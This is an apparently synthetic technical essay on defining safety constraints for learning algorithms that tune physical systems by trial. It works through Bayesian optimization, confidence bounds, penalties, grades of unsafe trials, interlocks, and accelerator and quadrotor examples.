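# Specifying safety constraints for learning agents: unsafe trials and suboptimal trials in costly physical experiments

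## Learning by trial on physical hardware

An algorithm can tune a machine by running it, scoring the run and choosing what to try next. In some bad runs the machine only performs poorly, while others break a gearbox, hurt someone or cause some other irreversible loss. A standard learning algorithm receives just a low score in both cases.

A safety constraint adds a second number to each run, alongside its score. Engineers choose a measurable quantity and a limit on it, and combine them into a safety function g, which is zero or positive when the run is safe. A run is unsafe if g is below zero, whatever its score, and suboptimal if it scores poorly but does no lasting harm. Most safe learning methods modify standard methods that have no safety function.

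### The trial loop

A trial is one run of a chosen setting on the physical system. *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* (Stenger, Brunzema and colleagues, 2026) illustrates a sequence of trials with a cart-pole, a cart on a track that carries a free-swinging pendulum. The controller has to keep the pendulum upright while the cart follows jumps in its target position. It computes the cart's command by multiplying four state variables by four gains. To keep the example simple, the algorithm tunes only the gain k₄, between −10 and −2.

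Each trial lasts 30 seconds and contains three jumps. The score comes from the recorded trajectory. At every time step the cost is the absolute value of a weighted sum of the state variables, plus the size of the command, and the average over the run is the cost of that gain. Low cost is good, so the performance f is the cost with its sign reversed, and the algorithm tries to make f as large as possible. The loop then goes like this:

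1. Run a few starting settings and record their scores.
2. Fit a probabilistic model to all the trials so far.
3. Use the model to rate every setting in the range, and pick the one with the highest rating.
4. Run that setting, add its score to the data and go back to step 2, until the budget runs out.

This procedure is Bayesian optimization, and the rating in step 3 is its acquisition function. Scores are noisy, so the best one may just be due to luck. For the final choice, Stenger and colleagues advise keeping the tried setting with the best predicted performance.

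On the cart-pole, the algorithm began by trying three random gains. The model predicted good performance near the lower end of the range, but its predictions there were very uncertain, so the algorithm next tried −10, the lower limit. The following two trials were close to the best gain found so far, and the one after that was in a different region. By the tenth step, the model had located the optimum accurately despite substantial noise.

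The algorithm jumped to −10, at the edge of the search range, partly because it had no data there. No step in the loop checks whether a gain is safe to run. This is harmless in a code example, but on a real cart an unstable gain may force the operator to stop the run to protect the hardware. Even so, 57 of the 110 hardware studies in the survey added no extension to the loop.

### Why trials are few

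Frazier (2018), in *A Tutorial on Bayesian Optimization*, says that experimenters can typically run a few hundred evaluations at most, because each one takes hours or uses up money or laboratory materials. Trials on hardware also cause wear. Telrandhe and Sharma (2026), in *Practice Is Not Free*, studied a small 3D-printed arm that moves a cube from a table to a tray and back. For every attempt they logged the time, the total joint travel (a stand-in for motor wear) and any call for human help. In the first unattended session, which lasted ten minutes, six of eleven attempts succeeded. The five failures took 242 of the 434 seconds of execution time, or 56%. Even harmless failures took longer than successes, because a success took 18 to 40 seconds, while a failing arm could keep trying until the limit of about 48 seconds.

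Other machines limit trials in different ways. *The Open Ant* (2026) describes a walking robot for learning experiments and notes that motors, gearboxes and structural parts must survive the wear of random exploration. In *In-Situ Inverse Design of a Plasma Metamaterial Beam Steering Device* (2026), the algorithm controlled 91 plasma discharges. Long warm-up times, duty-cycle limits and occasional misfires restricted the number of runs and made the objective drift, so the same setting could score differently later.

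Fusion research is an extreme case. Sonker, Capone and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Timescale Dynamics Model Bayesian Optimization for Plasma Stabilization in Tokamaks*, tuned the plasma heating in DIII-D, a tokamak fusion reactor where operating costs usually permit only a handful of runs. Four of their eight runs avoided the instability they were trying to prevent, more than double the historical rate. They scored each run by the time until the instability appeared. Such instabilities often lead to disruptions, which can severely damage the reactor walls, but the score does not depend on whether a disruption follows.

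With enough machines and time, it is possible to learn from a very large number of trials. One experiment in *Models Matter* (2026), a study of robots learning tasks that involve contact with objects, took 693,000 trials on 22 robots over 68 days. The learning trials totaled about 15,000 hours, and hardware safety and upkeep took about 200 more. Anyone with one machine and a few dozen trials needs a model to learn much more from each trial.

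### Gaussian processes and confidence bounds

The usual model is a Gaussian process. For every setting x, tried or not, it gives a predicted value μ(x) and a standard deviation σ(x) that expresses how uncertain the prediction is. Behind both numbers is a kernel, a function k(x, x′) that states how strongly the values at two settings should resemble each other. Nearby settings get a high covariance and distant ones a low covariance. With a prior mean of zero, the predictions are

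μ(x) = k(x)ᵀ (K + s²I)⁻¹ y

σ²(x) = k(x, x) − k(x)ᵀ (K + s²I)⁻¹ k(x)

where y lists the scores so far, k(x) lists the covariances between x and each tried setting, K holds the covariances among the tried settings, s² is the variance of the measurement noise and I is the identity matrix.

With a single noise-free trial and a prior variance of 1, the formulas simplify to μ(x) = ρy and σ(x) = √(1 − ρ²), where ρ is the correlation between x and the tried setting. In an illustrative example, a cart-pole trial at a gain of −6 scores y = 1, on a scale where 0 is average. The kernel gives this setting a correlation of 0.8 with a gain of −7 and 0.1 with a gain of −10. At −7 the model predicts a score of 0.8 with a standard deviation of 0.6. At −10 it predicts 0.1 with a standard deviation of 0.995, which is barely more informative than the prior.

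Once the kernel and noise level are fixed, the predictive variance σ² depends only on where the trials were, not on their scores, so an unexpectedly bad result does not increase it. A kernel that assumes too much smoothness therefore produces wrong predictions with too little uncertainty. This is dangerous for a safety function because an unsafe trial may be predicted to be safe.

Confidence bounds combine the model's predicted mean μ and standard deviation σ into an interval from μ − βσ to μ + βσ. With β = 1.96, the interval at any one setting has a 95% probability of containing the true value, according to the model. *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints* (Berkenkamp, Krause and Schoellig, 2016) gives a different calculation for covering every setting and every trial at once, under assumptions about the function's smoothness and the noise. Safe Bayesian optimization requires every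 trial to satisfy the constraints, but Stenger and colleagues report that most applications of it fix β at a value such as 2 or 3. This often produces cautious behaviour without guaranteeing that the intervals hold for all settings and trials.

In the example, β = 2 gives an interval from −0.4 to 2.0 at a gain of −7 and from −1.89 to 2.09 at a gain of −10. A search for performance uses the upper end of the interval. A setting counts as safe only if the lower end of the interval for the safety function g, which is a pessimistic value, is at least zero.

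### Choosing the next trial

The obvious rule is to run the setting with the highest predicted performance. Srinivas, Kakade and colleagues (2009), in *Gaussian Process Optimization in the Bandit Setting*, found that rule too greedy, since it tends to get stuck at the first decent peak. Their alternative, the upper confidence bound rule, picks the setting with the largest

UCB(x) = μ(x) + βσ(x)

With β = 2, the gain of −7 has a rating of 0.8 + 2 × 0.6 = 2.0 and the gain of −10 has a rating of 0.1 + 2 × 0.995 = 2.09, so the next trial uses −10. With β = 1, the ratings are 1.4 and about 1.1, so the next trial uses −7 instead. Theoretical schedules raise β as the trials accumulate, but these can cause too much exploration in practice, and most people now keep β constant.

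Expected improvement has no such multiplier. Frazier derives it from a thought experiment. Suppose exactly one trial remains, and afterwards one must keep the best setting tried. If the best score so far is f*, a trial at x gains f(x) − f* when it beats f* and nothing otherwise. Nobody knows f(x) in advance, so the rule takes the average gain under the model's predictions. *Joint Parameter and State-Space Bayesian Optimization* (2026) gives the closed form for maximization, which in the notation used above is

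EI(x) = σ(x) [φ(z) + zΦ(z)], with z = (μ(x) − f*) / σ(x)

where φ and Φ are the density and the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. With f* = 1, the gain of −7 has z = −0.33 and an expected improvement of about 0.15. The gain of −10 has z = −0.90 and an expected improvement of about 0.10. This rule picks −7, where the upper confidence bound with β = 2 picked −10, from the same model and the same single trial.

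The disagreement may matter less than it seems. Stenger and colleagues compared a logarithmic version of expected improvement, the upper confidence bound and an information-based rule on a harder cart-pole task with four gains, allowing 40 trials per run and repeating each method 20 times. Their median performances were −4310, −4357 and −4321, and the differences were not statistically significant. Spreading the trials evenly over the range, without a model, reached −4647. This was only one simulated task, though, and the survey generally recommends the information-based rule when the scores are noisy. The standard formula for expected improvement assumes noise-free scores.

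Neither formula contains g. Both also give credit for uncertainty, and so draw trials toward settings about which the data say least.

### Regret

Researchers compare algorithms by regret, the performance lost relative to the best possible choice. If x* is the best setting, a trial at x has an instantaneous regret of f(x*) − f(x). Cumulative regret is the sum of these over all trials, while simple regret is the regret of the setting the algorithm recommends at the end.

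Suppose the best achievable performance, f(x*), is 2.0 and four trials have true performances of 1.0, 1.4, 0.5 and 1.8. The instantaneous regrets are 1.0, 0.6, 1.5 and 0.2, and the cumulative regret is 3.3. If the algorithm recommends the fourth setting, the simple regret is 0.2. Simple regret suits a tuning session on a test bench, where only the final controller matters, while cumulative regret suits a production line that has to sell what it makes during tuning. On real hardware, both can only be estimated because nobody knows f(x*).

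Srinivas and colleagues call an algorithm no-regret if its average regret per trial shrinks to zero as trials continue. This is a strong property, but it does not guarantee safety. Ten ruinous trials at the start, each with finite regret, have almost no effect on the average in the long run. If two trials have equal scores, one that bends a shaft adds as much regret as one that only causes a wobble.

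### How fast a function can change

To say anything about a setting before running it, one has to assume that the function does not change too abruptly. The Lipschitz constant L puts a number on that. It is a limit on how fast the function can change: for any two settings, the values differ by at most L times the distance between them,

|g(x) − g(x′)| ≤ L‖x − x′‖

Let g be the margin, in degrees, between the pendulum's largest tilt in a run and the largest tilt allowed. Suppose a trial at a gain of −6 leaves a margin of 3 degrees, and g changes by at most L = 2 degrees per unit of gain. Then g is at least 1 degree at a gain of −7 and at least 0 at −7.5. At −10 the lower bound is −5 degrees, so the trial at −6 doesn't show whether that gain is safe. Berkenkamp and colleagues extend a set of safe settings in this way, using the lower confidence bound on g instead of the measured value.

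The Lipschitz bound L is difficult to obtain. *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2024) rejects estimating it from trials when the safety constraint is hard, because those trials would already have to be safe. A follow-up, *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (2025), suggests using physical knowledge of the system or a high-fidelity simulation. Both sources are reasonable, but either can be wrong, and if L is too small, the algorithm marks unsafe settings as safe.

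### When the agent acts step by step

In the cart-pole example, the tuning algorithm picks one gain, and a fixed controller handles the next 30 seconds. A reinforcement learning agent instead observes the state at each moment, chooses an action and receives a reward, and it tries to collect as much reward as possible over time. It learns a policy, a rule that assigns actions to states. In deep reinforcement learning, the policy is a neural network with thousands or millions of parameters. Stenger and colleagues note that such training typically takes millions of interactions, whereas tuning a few gains may take tens of experiments. However, the network can learn behaviour that no fixed controller structure would allow. Approving a setting before the run is no longer enough to ensure safety, because a single action in the middle of a run can cause damage, but the agent also has a chance at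 every step to move away from danger.

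## Deciding whether a bad trial is unsafe or only poor

Engineers have to decide in advance which bad outcomes count as unsafe, whether the learner chooses a single gain or a new motor command every few milliseconds. If their definition is too narrow, the algorithm can wreck the machine. A definition that is too broad will make the algorithm avoid settings that risk only a low score, and the best setting may be among them.

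### Objective, feasibility and safety

Kim, Allmendinger and López-Ibáñez (2021), in *Safe Learning and Optimization Techniques*, divide the problem into an objective and two kinds of constraint. With every limit written so that zero or more is acceptable, the task is to

maximize f(x)

subject to cᵢ(x) ≥ 0 for each feasibility constraint i

and gⱼ(x) = sⱼ(x) − hⱼ ≥ 0 for each safety constraint j

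where s is a measured quantity and h is its threshold.

A feasibility constraint describes what a solution needs in order to be useful, such as meeting a design requirement or staying within an instrument's range. A trial that violates it may fail to run or give an unusable result, but it does no serious harm. Violating a safety constraint causes an irrecoverable loss, and Kim and colleagues give the examples of a broken experimental kit and a death. A search can therefore violate a feasibility constraint many times as long as its final solution satisfies it, whereas a safety constraint applies during every trial.

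Consider a robot arm that carries a cup of hot tea over a distance of two metres. *ANNIE* (2025), a study of robot safety, includes this hazard: an arm that moves too fast can scald someone even if it never loses its grip on the cup. Let f be the delivery time with its sign reversed, and let the arm's speed limit be 0.5 metres per second, so that g is 0.5 minus the peak speed. With illustrative numbers, all four combinations of safety and score are possible:

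| | Good score | Poor score |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | Delivers in 6 s, peak speed 0.4 m/s (g = 0.1) | Delivers in 25 s, peak speed 0.1 m/s (g = 0.4) |
| Unsafe | Delivers in 3 s, peak speed 0.9 m/s (g = −0.4) | Swings the wrong way at 0.9 m/s and hits a shelf (g = −0.4) |

The three-second delivery has the best score of the four, so an algorithm that receives only the times will keep returning to it. Feasibility is separate from both score and safety. If the cup has to end up on a coaster, setting it down gently beside the coaster is safe but infeasible, while carrying it to the coaster at 0.9 metres per second is feasible but unsafe.

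Kim and colleagues count every violation of a safety constraint as a failure, including the crash of an expensive simulation, which they call relatively innocuous. A crash wastes computing time, but anyone can restart the simulation, so the crash does not meet their own test of irrecoverable loss. Like a breakage, it ends the run early and shows that the setting failed but not by how much. Treating such cases as crash constraints reserves the word "unsafe" for irrecoverable losses.

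### The same prediction with different consequences

Often the score is also the safety measure, and a trial is unsafe whenever its score falls below a threshold. *Are Evolutionary Algorithms Safe Optimizers?* (Kim, Allmendinger and López-Ibáñez, 2022) cites experiments on rats with spinal cord injuries, in which researchers searched for electrical stimulation settings that would improve leg muscle activity. A bad enough setting harms the animal's rehabilitation, so no unsafe trial was acceptable.

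In other experiments a low score is harmless, but the model's predictions look the same as when a low score is unsafe. For example, setting A might have a predicted score of 80 with a standard deviation of 2, and setting B a predicted score of 50 with a standard deviation of 20. With β = 2, the confidence interval runs from 76 to 84 for A and from 10 to 90 for B. The upper confidence bound rule selects B because its upper bound of 90 is higher than A's 84.

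This is sound if a low score only wastes a run. According to the model, B has just a 7% chance of scoring above 80, but a low score affects only one run, and if B turns out to be better than A, every later run can use it. On a production line, trying B once loses an average of 80 − 50 = 30 points. Under the expected improvement formula, with 80 as the score to beat, the chance of finding a better setting is worth about 0.59 points per later run, so the trial is worthwhile if more than about 51 runs remain. On a test bench, only the final setting matters, so the 30 points don't count.

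Suppose that any score below 40 means a part has broken. The safety function is then g = f − 40, and its lower bound is 36 for A and −30 for B. Safe Bayesian optimization would reject B, which has a 31% chance of breaking the machine according to the model. B's predicted score and upper bound are the same as before, so B is rejected only because a low score now means a broken part.

Regret does not reflect this change, because it rests on the assumption that learning can continue after any trial. If the machine breaks on the third of 100 planned trials, the other 97 never happen. In *Physical AI*, a survey of learning robots, Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026) point out that a failed attempt may damage an object or leave the robot unable to continue its plan. They assess efficiency (the time, energy and human effort spent on learning) separately from safety, which they define as keeping risks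 within stated limits.

One could correct the regret calculation by including the points lost from the missing trials. Without the breakage, each of the 97 trials could have scored 80 with setting A, so the loss is 7,760 points. A 31% chance of that loss is an expected loss of about 2,400 points. The possible improvement from B is only about 57 points over the same trials, so B is clearly a bad choice.

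### Would a large penalty be enough?

The last calculation settled the matter by including the cost of breakage, without any safety constraint. If "unsafe" only means "very costly", as this might suggest, an engineer could subtract a large penalty from the score of any trial that breaks something and use an ordinary algorithm for the rest.

Decision theory supports this view. In expected utility theory, a rational person weights the value of each possible outcome by its probability and picks the option with the highest total. If breakage were an infinite loss, almost no trial would be worth running, because a Gaussian process gives almost every setting some chance of being unsafe, and even a tiny chance of an infinite loss outweighs any benefit. People who run machines accept some risk for some benefit, so they behave as if the loss were finite. Engineers set such values openly. The US Department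 of Defense's *System Safety* (2012), better known as MIL-STD-882E, puts a loss of $10 million in the same severity category as a death. Kim and colleagues themselves suggest that the real cost of a violation may decide how much performance to give up for fewer unsafe trials.

This is mostly right about what people should care about, but it causes problems when the penalty is included in the scores that a learning algorithm receives.

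Someone has to choose the size of the penalty for breaking the machine, and the choice of setting can depend on it. Suppose setting C has an expected score of 100 before any penalty and a 1% chance of breaking the machine. With a penalty of 1,000 points, its expected value is 90, which beats the 80 points of setting A. With a penalty of 10,000, its expected value is zero. The two settings are equal at a penalty of 2,000, and the trial data don't show whether the right penalty is higher or lower than that.

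Published penalties often look like conventions. *Robots that can adapt like animals*, a 2014 study of robots that learn to work around damage, gave any arm movement with a self-collision a fixed performance of −1 metre in a task that involved dropping a ball into a bin. *Adaptive Cost-Sensitive Machine Learning for Autonomous Robot Navigation Failure Prediction* (2026) assigned a cost of 25 to collisions when training a program to predict a mobile robot's failures. With fixed cost weights, the program caught 96.6% of the collision samples but had a false-alarm rate of 41.3%. A more cautious version caught 98.4%. According to the study, that version is defensible only where a collision is catastrophic compared with an interruption, so someone still has to judge this for each robot.

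Setting a safety threshold also involves judgement, but an engineer can look up the torque at which a gearbox fails, or measure it by breaking a spare. There is no similar test for how many points an injury is worth.

A large penalty also makes the score drop abruptly, which a smooth model fits badly. Suppose an algorithm has tried a dial at 0, where the machine scored 80, and at 1, where it broke. The run at 1 would have scored 60 without the penalty, but the engineer recorded −1,000. Assume noise-free scores, a prior mean of zero and a correlation of exp(−d²/2) between two settings a distance d apart. A Gaussian process then predicts a score of about 434 at −1, compared with 44 if the engineer had recorded 60. The fitted curve falls so steeply between 0 and 1 that it keeps rising below 0, so the penalty makes an untested setting look better than any the machine has tried.

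Between the two trials, the error is in the opposite direction. The prediction at 0.5 is about −505, so the algorithm will avoid that setting even if it is safe. A smaller penalty distorts the predictions less, but it also makes the algorithm less likely to avoid unsafe settings.

Finally, an algorithm that receives only penalized scores has to incur a penalty before it can learn what is unsafe. In the navigation study, the main simulation produced no collisions, so the collision penalty of 25 had no effect on the results. The researchers changed how the simulated robot kept its distance from obstacles and ran 600 more episodes, 108 of which ended in contact. On hardware, those would have been 108 real collisions. The 2014 study simulated each movement before running it on the arm, so the algorithm could be penalized for a predicted self-collision without the arm hitting itself. This method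 depends on how accurately the simulator predicts collisions.

The objection still holds in a narrower form. An engineer can fit one model to the score and another to the safety function g, calculate each setting's probability of a violation, and multiply it by the cost of a violation. The score then has no sudden drop, and a shrinking margin gives some warning before an accident. But this method requires the same measurements and the same model of g as a safety constraint, and removes only the fixed limit. It is reasonable when a violation would damage a machine part with a known price and delivery time, but much harder to justify when the engineer has to put a price on an injury.

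Penalties have fewer drawbacks for infeasible trials. Kim and colleagues (2022) note that optimizers often penalize these trials to keep the search among usable solutions. The sudden drop in score can still distort the model, but a trial that incurs the penalty does no harm.

### Five grades of bad trial

Two labels, safe and unsafe, are too few for planning an experiment. A workable scale has five grades:

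| Grade | What happens | How to treat it |
|---|---|---|
| Poor | The run finishes with a low score | Give the algorithm the score |
| Infeasible | The run cannot start, or nobody can use its result | Feasibility constraint |
| Recoverable crash | The run stops early, and a reset restores the machine | Crash constraint, with a limit on the number |
| Damaging | The run destroys or degrades equipment | Safety constraint |
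| Injurious | The run hurts someone | Safety constraint, with no violations allowed |

*ANNIE* has a coarser scale, which groups equipment damage, environmental disruption and task failure in one level for risks without direct harm to people. For a learning robot these need separate levels, since it can try again after a failed task but perhaps not after a broken joint.

Most trials in OpenAI's protein-design tests of November 2026 were poor. The company's model GPT-6.2 designed small proteins meant to attach to a target protein, and specialized models supplied the amino-acid sequences and chose which candidates to test. OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* reports evidence of binding across all five targets. *OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (2026), from the Chinese news portal 凤凰网, reports that 35 of the 322 designs (10.9%) bound. The other 287 used materials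 and laboratory time, but a protein that fails to bind does not stop the laboratory from testing the next one. If researchers had classed failure to bind as unsafe and allowed no unsafe trials, the first failure would have ended the search.

The same tests show that a success rate is a poor measure of danger. When the model redesigned the binding loops of six nanobodies, which are small antibody fragments, 128 of 182 sequences (70%) bound. Failures were much rarer than in the first task, but each had the same modest consequence.

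Software can remove many infeasible trials before they use any materials. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks build an autonomous lab* describes a system in which OpenAI's GPT-5 designed experiments for a robotic laboratory. A program passed a design to the lab only after checking that it was scientifically sound and that the robots could carry it out.

An experiment can pass a check of this kind and still be unsafe. *Safe-SDL* (2026) proposes a safety framework for self-driving laboratories, where AI plans experiments and robots perform them. It deals with commands that are valid as code but physically dangerous, with consequences such as thermal runaway (a reaction that heats itself faster and faster), equipment collisions and the release of toxic substances.

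The A-Lab in Berkeley, which makes and tests new materials around the clock, is a good example of a lab with recoverable crashes. Sisson (2026) reports in *Robots run the experiments. Grad students fix them from bed* that a jammed rack, a spilled sample or an empty supply of an ingredient halts the work. If the robots can't reset themselves, a graduate student receives an alert, looks through the laboratory's cameras and tries to fix the problem remotely. A crash like this wastes a few hours of work and interrupts someone's sleep.

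A similar mistake elsewhere can be damaging. *RABIT, a Robot Arm Bug Intervention Tool for Self-Driving Labs* (Wattoo, Vitis and colleagues, 2024) describes how an inexperienced researcher can enter the wrong target location and send a robot arm into expensive equipment.

Some trials are only poor individually but become unsafe when repeated many times. According to *Robots that can adapt like animals*, a single self-collision is unlikely to break the arm, but hundreds of them wear out the gearboxes because each motor keeps pushing for a while before it detects that it cannot move. The researchers ran the learning algorithm 210 times, so they had good reason to screen out self-collisions.

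The consequences of a trial can also worsen after it ends. *PREVENT* (2025), a study of mobile robot chemists, describes how spills and broken glassware can lead to toxic exposure, fire or an explosion if nobody deals with them. The robots may miss them because their laser scanners and force sensors do not detect small hazards such as a vial or a puddle on the floor. *Chemist Eye* (2025), which presents a monitoring system for such laboratories, adds that robots might keep working through a fire unless someone shuts them down manually. A spilled sample is therefore a recoverable crash only if the laboratory detects it and the substance does no harm in the meantime.

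### Comparison with an engineering standard

MIL-STD-882E sorts accidents, which it calls mishaps, by what they could do to people, property and the environment. A mishap belongs to a category if it could cause any one of the listed results. Leaving out the environmental criteria, the categories are:

| Category | Harm to people | Monetary loss |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Death or permanent total disability | $10 million or more |
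| Critical | Permanent partial disability, or at least three people in hospital | $1 million to under $10 million |
| Marginal | Injury or illness with at least one lost work day | $100,000 to under $1 million |
| Negligible | Injury or illness without a lost work day | Under $100,000 |

This table doesn't cover poor trials, infeasible trials or most recoverable crashes, because they cause no injury or damage. Damaging and injurious trials can fall into any of the four categories, depending on the repair cost or the severity of the injury.

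The dollar limits suit military programmes better than a university laboratory. If a learning algorithm destroys a robot arm worth $60,000, the loss is negligible under the standard, but it ends the experiment for a laboratory with only one arm. Programmes may use their own definitions with formal approval, and a laboratory could set its limits by what it can replace in the time available. The monetary figure should include building repairs, environmental cleanup, injuries and fines as well as the broken part, as it does under the standard.

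The categories are more useful for injurious trials, where the five-grade scale puts every injury, from a bruise to a death, in the same grade. A possible bruise and a possible death both warrant a safety constraint, but a possible death requires much stronger evidence that the constraint will hold.

The standard also rates severity and probability separately, then combines them into a risk level. A catastrophic mishap that is unlikely but possible during the life of a machine is rated "serious", and a negligible one that is likely to happen often is rated "medium". An accident that is unlikely in normal use may be much more likely while an algorithm is learning, because the algorithm runs settings that an experienced operator would never choose.

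The standard bases severity on potential consequences, and engineers should grade trials the same way. If the arm swings at full speed and misses a technician's head, no one is hurt, but the next run with the same setting may injure someone. *Steering towards safe self-driving laboratories* (2024) includes near misses among the accidents laboratories should guard against. An engineer who grades trials only by their outcomes will record such a run as safe, and the algorithm may repeat it.

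### Interlocks and other ways to change the grade

The grade of a trial depends partly on the equipment around it. For example, suppose a gearbox breaks at a torque of 60 newton-metres, and an algorithm proposes a movement that would reach 70. Without protection, this trial is damaging. If an interlock, a device that stops a machine when it reaches a limit, cuts the motor at 45 newton-metres, the trial is a recoverable crash, because someone can reset the arm and continue the search.

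An interlock prevents damage only if the machine stops in time. Suppose the interlock trips at 45 newton-metres, the torque rises by 500 newton-metres per second, and the motor takes 20 milliseconds to shut off. The torque climbs by another 10 newton-metres and peaks at 55, which the gearbox survives. With a delay of 40 milliseconds, the torque peaks at 65 and the gearbox breaks. The engineers can treat the 45 newton-metre limit as a crash constraint, but they still need a safety constraint at 60, and they have to test the delay under the fastest movement the algorithm could request.

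A working interlock can also limit what the algorithm learns. When the interlock stops a trial, the algorithm may record only that the trial stopped, not a score for the full movement or how much higher the torque would have gone. But with the interlock in place, the engineers can allow some failures.

*Rise of the Robochemist* (2025), a review of laboratory robotics, notes that interlocks and enclosures already help protect operators from hazardous substances. They cannot remove the risk entirely, because people still set up the equipment, supervise it and often intervene. An experiment that is harmless to someone outside a shield can still injure a technician who opens the shield to clear a jam.

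MIL-STD-882E ranks protective measures by effectiveness, and devices that interrupt an accident in progress rank only third. Designers should first try to remove the hazard, then change the design to make an accident less severe or less likely. Warning devices rank fourth, followed by signs, procedures, training and protective equipment. For catastrophic and critical hazards, the standard advises against relying on this last group alone.

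For the robot arm, removing the hazard could mean fitting a motor too weak to break the gearbox. The agent could also learn on cheaper hardware. The *Robotic Arm Testbed*, built by the Systopia research group at the University of British Columbia, imitates a small self-driving laboratory with less precise arms and devices. Researchers can run potentially unsafe programs on it without risking extensive damage. A collision may still break something, but it costs far less than in the real laboratory. However, results from less precise arms may not carry over to better ones.

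Software can also block a dangerous trial before it starts. *Semantic Representation for Agentic Self-Play in Automated Laboratories* (2026) describes a system that first runs each experiment in a digital twin, a simulated copy of the laboratory. The system checks container volumes, clearances, stirring speeds and chemical compatibility, and blocks experiments that break the rules. *Safe-SDL* combines a similar check with limits that apply while the hardware is moving. Both are separate from the AI planner, so safety does not depend on the planner being right. A blocked experiment uses almost no resources, and the algorithm can treat it as infeasible. But if the digital twin has the wrong volume for a container, the real one may overflow. An interlock that responds to a physical level sensor would still work.

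Stopping can be dangerous. A robot arm that halts abruptly may throw hot tea over the person next to it, and a flying quadrotor falls if its motors cut out. Engineers therefore have to judge the safety of both the stop and the movement it interrupts before they treat the interlock's limit as a crash constraint.

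## Choosing the measured quantity and the threshold

The safety function g has to come from the recording of a run, and its value should fall toward zero before anything breaks.

### From a hazard to a safety function

Take the robot arm from the interlock example, whose gearbox breaks at a torque of 60 newton-metres. An engineer can build its safety function in five steps:

1. Name the harm: the gearbox breaks.
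2. Find a precursor, a measurable quantity that changes before the harm occurs. Here it is the torque T at the joint.
3. Take the worst value over the whole run, which is the highest torque at any moment.
4. Subtract it from the limit: g = 60 − max T(t).
5. Add a margin for noise and for anything the sensor misses. With a margin of 10, g = 50 − max T(t).

For some quantities, low values are the dangerous ones, so the safety function is instead the measured value minus the threshold. Berkenkamp and colleagues give the example of a robot near an obstacle. The measured quantity is the smallest distance between them along the robot's path, and the threshold is the required clearance.

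Step 3 is easy to get wrong because most scores are averages, and averaging can hide a brief, damaging peak. Suppose one five-second run holds a steady torque of 30 newton-metres. Another stays at 10 for 4.9 seconds, then jerks to 70 for the remaining 0.1 seconds and breaks the gearbox. The average torques are 30 and 11.2, so a safety function based on the average rates the second run as much safer. If the function uses peak torque instead, g is 20 for the steady run and −20 for the jerky one.

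If harm builds up gradually, as when a motor overheats, a brief peak in current may not matter. The engineer should then measure the accumulated quantity, here the motor's temperature, and take its highest value.

The sensor can also miss a peak. In the quadrotor experiments described below, the system recorded 350 samples in five seconds, or about one every 14 milliseconds. A peak shorter than that can fall between two samples, which is one reason for the margin in step 5.

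### Margins and noise

Kirschner, Mutný and colleagues (2022), in *Tuning Particle Accelerators with Safety Constraints using Bayesian Optimization*, had to write safety functions for a much larger machine, a proton accelerator at the Paul Scherrer Institute in Switzerland. Stray beam particles can damage it, so a protection system stops the beam when a signal passes its interruption limit. The team used 224 signals, mostly from beam-loss monitors and from current and temperature sensors in the collimators, which trim the beam. With the sign reversed so that safe values are positive, each safety function was

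gᵢ(x) = (limitᵢ − signalᵢ(x)) / limitᵢ

Dividing the gap between a signal and its limit by the limit puts temperatures and currents on the same scale. A value of 0.1 means the signal is 10% below its limit.

The team built in two margins. If a signal had a warning limit below its interruption limit, they used the warning limit in the formula. They also required the model's lower confidence bound for g to be at least 0.1, not just zero.

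The 0.1 margin allows for noise. The model predicts the average value of g at a setting, and a single run can fall below that average. Suppose g averages 0.02 at a setting, with a standard deviation of 0.03 between runs. About 25% of runs would be unsafe, even if the model predicted the average exactly. With an average of 0.1, about 0.04% would be unsafe.

The warning limits were useful in a test at low beam power. CMA-ES, a standard search method that ignores safety constraints, crossed a warning limit at step 12, but the beam stayed on. Two other methods without safety constraints triggered beam interruptions at steps 12 and 19. The versions with constraints reduced the beam losses without interrupting the beam.

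An earlier experiment at full power had no 0.1 margin, and it merged all 224 safety functions into one by keeping only the worst value. One of the safe methods triggered an interruption, and its run ended after 110 steps. Another completed the task twice without an interruption. Kirschner and colleagues suspect that the interruption came from either noise on a monitor close to its limit or the merging, which can produce a function with sharp corners.

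Corners in the merged safety function are dangerous because one monitor's margin can fall unnoticed before the corner is reached. For example, monitor A might have margins of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 at magnet settings of 0, 1 and 2, while monitor B has margins of 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5. The merged safety function is then 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, so higher settings look increasingly safe. But if B keeps falling at the same rate, its margin reaches zero at a setting of 7. A separate model of B would have shown the decline from the first three trials. Separate models are also practical, since computation with all 224 constraints took about 1.5 seconds per step.

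### A quadrotor with a performance floor

A simpler approach is to skip the precursor and treat a low score as the danger sign. *Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes* (Berkenkamp, Schoellig and Krause, 2015) did this with a small commercial quadrotor, the Parrot AR.Drone 2.0. In each five-second run, the quadrotor had to move to a position one metre away while overhead cameras tracked it. The algorithm tuned two gains of a linear controller, one for the position error and one for the velocity. The cost function was a weighted sum of the squares of the position error, velocity, pitch angle, angular velocity and control command over the whole run.

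The only safety constraint was a minimum performance level, defined relative to 95% of the initial controller's cost. It was meant to exclude settings that performed significantly worse than the initial controller, which was stable but performed poorly.

The floor had to be below the initial controller's performance. Suppose that controller scores 100, and the model predicts a score between 98 and 102 for a neighbouring setting. A floor of 100 rules out the neighbour because it could score as low as 98, so the search can never leave its starting point. With a floor of 95, the search can try the neighbouring setting.

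Berkenkamp and colleagues deliberately included positive gains in the search range, although these were certain to crash the quadrotor. In 30 trials, the algorithm never evaluated a setting that performed below the floor, and it found a controller with a fast, smooth response. They say ordinary Bayesian optimization would have started with both gains at 0.1, where the model was least certain and the controller is unstable.

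The floor worked because the cost function included both the distance from the target and the control command. An unstable quadrotor moves further and further from its target, so its score becomes very low if the run is long enough. Excessive gains lowered the score through the control command, even before they caused a crash.

### The crash and the angular velocity limit

In 2016, Berkenkamp and colleagues repeated the one-metre move with a nonlinear controller. The algorithm now tuned a time constant, which determines how quickly the quadrotor moves toward its target, and a damping ratio, which limits overshoot. The score depended only on the root-mean-square position error, which is the square root of the average squared error across all time steps. The performance floor was defined relative to 75% of the initial controller's result on this measure.

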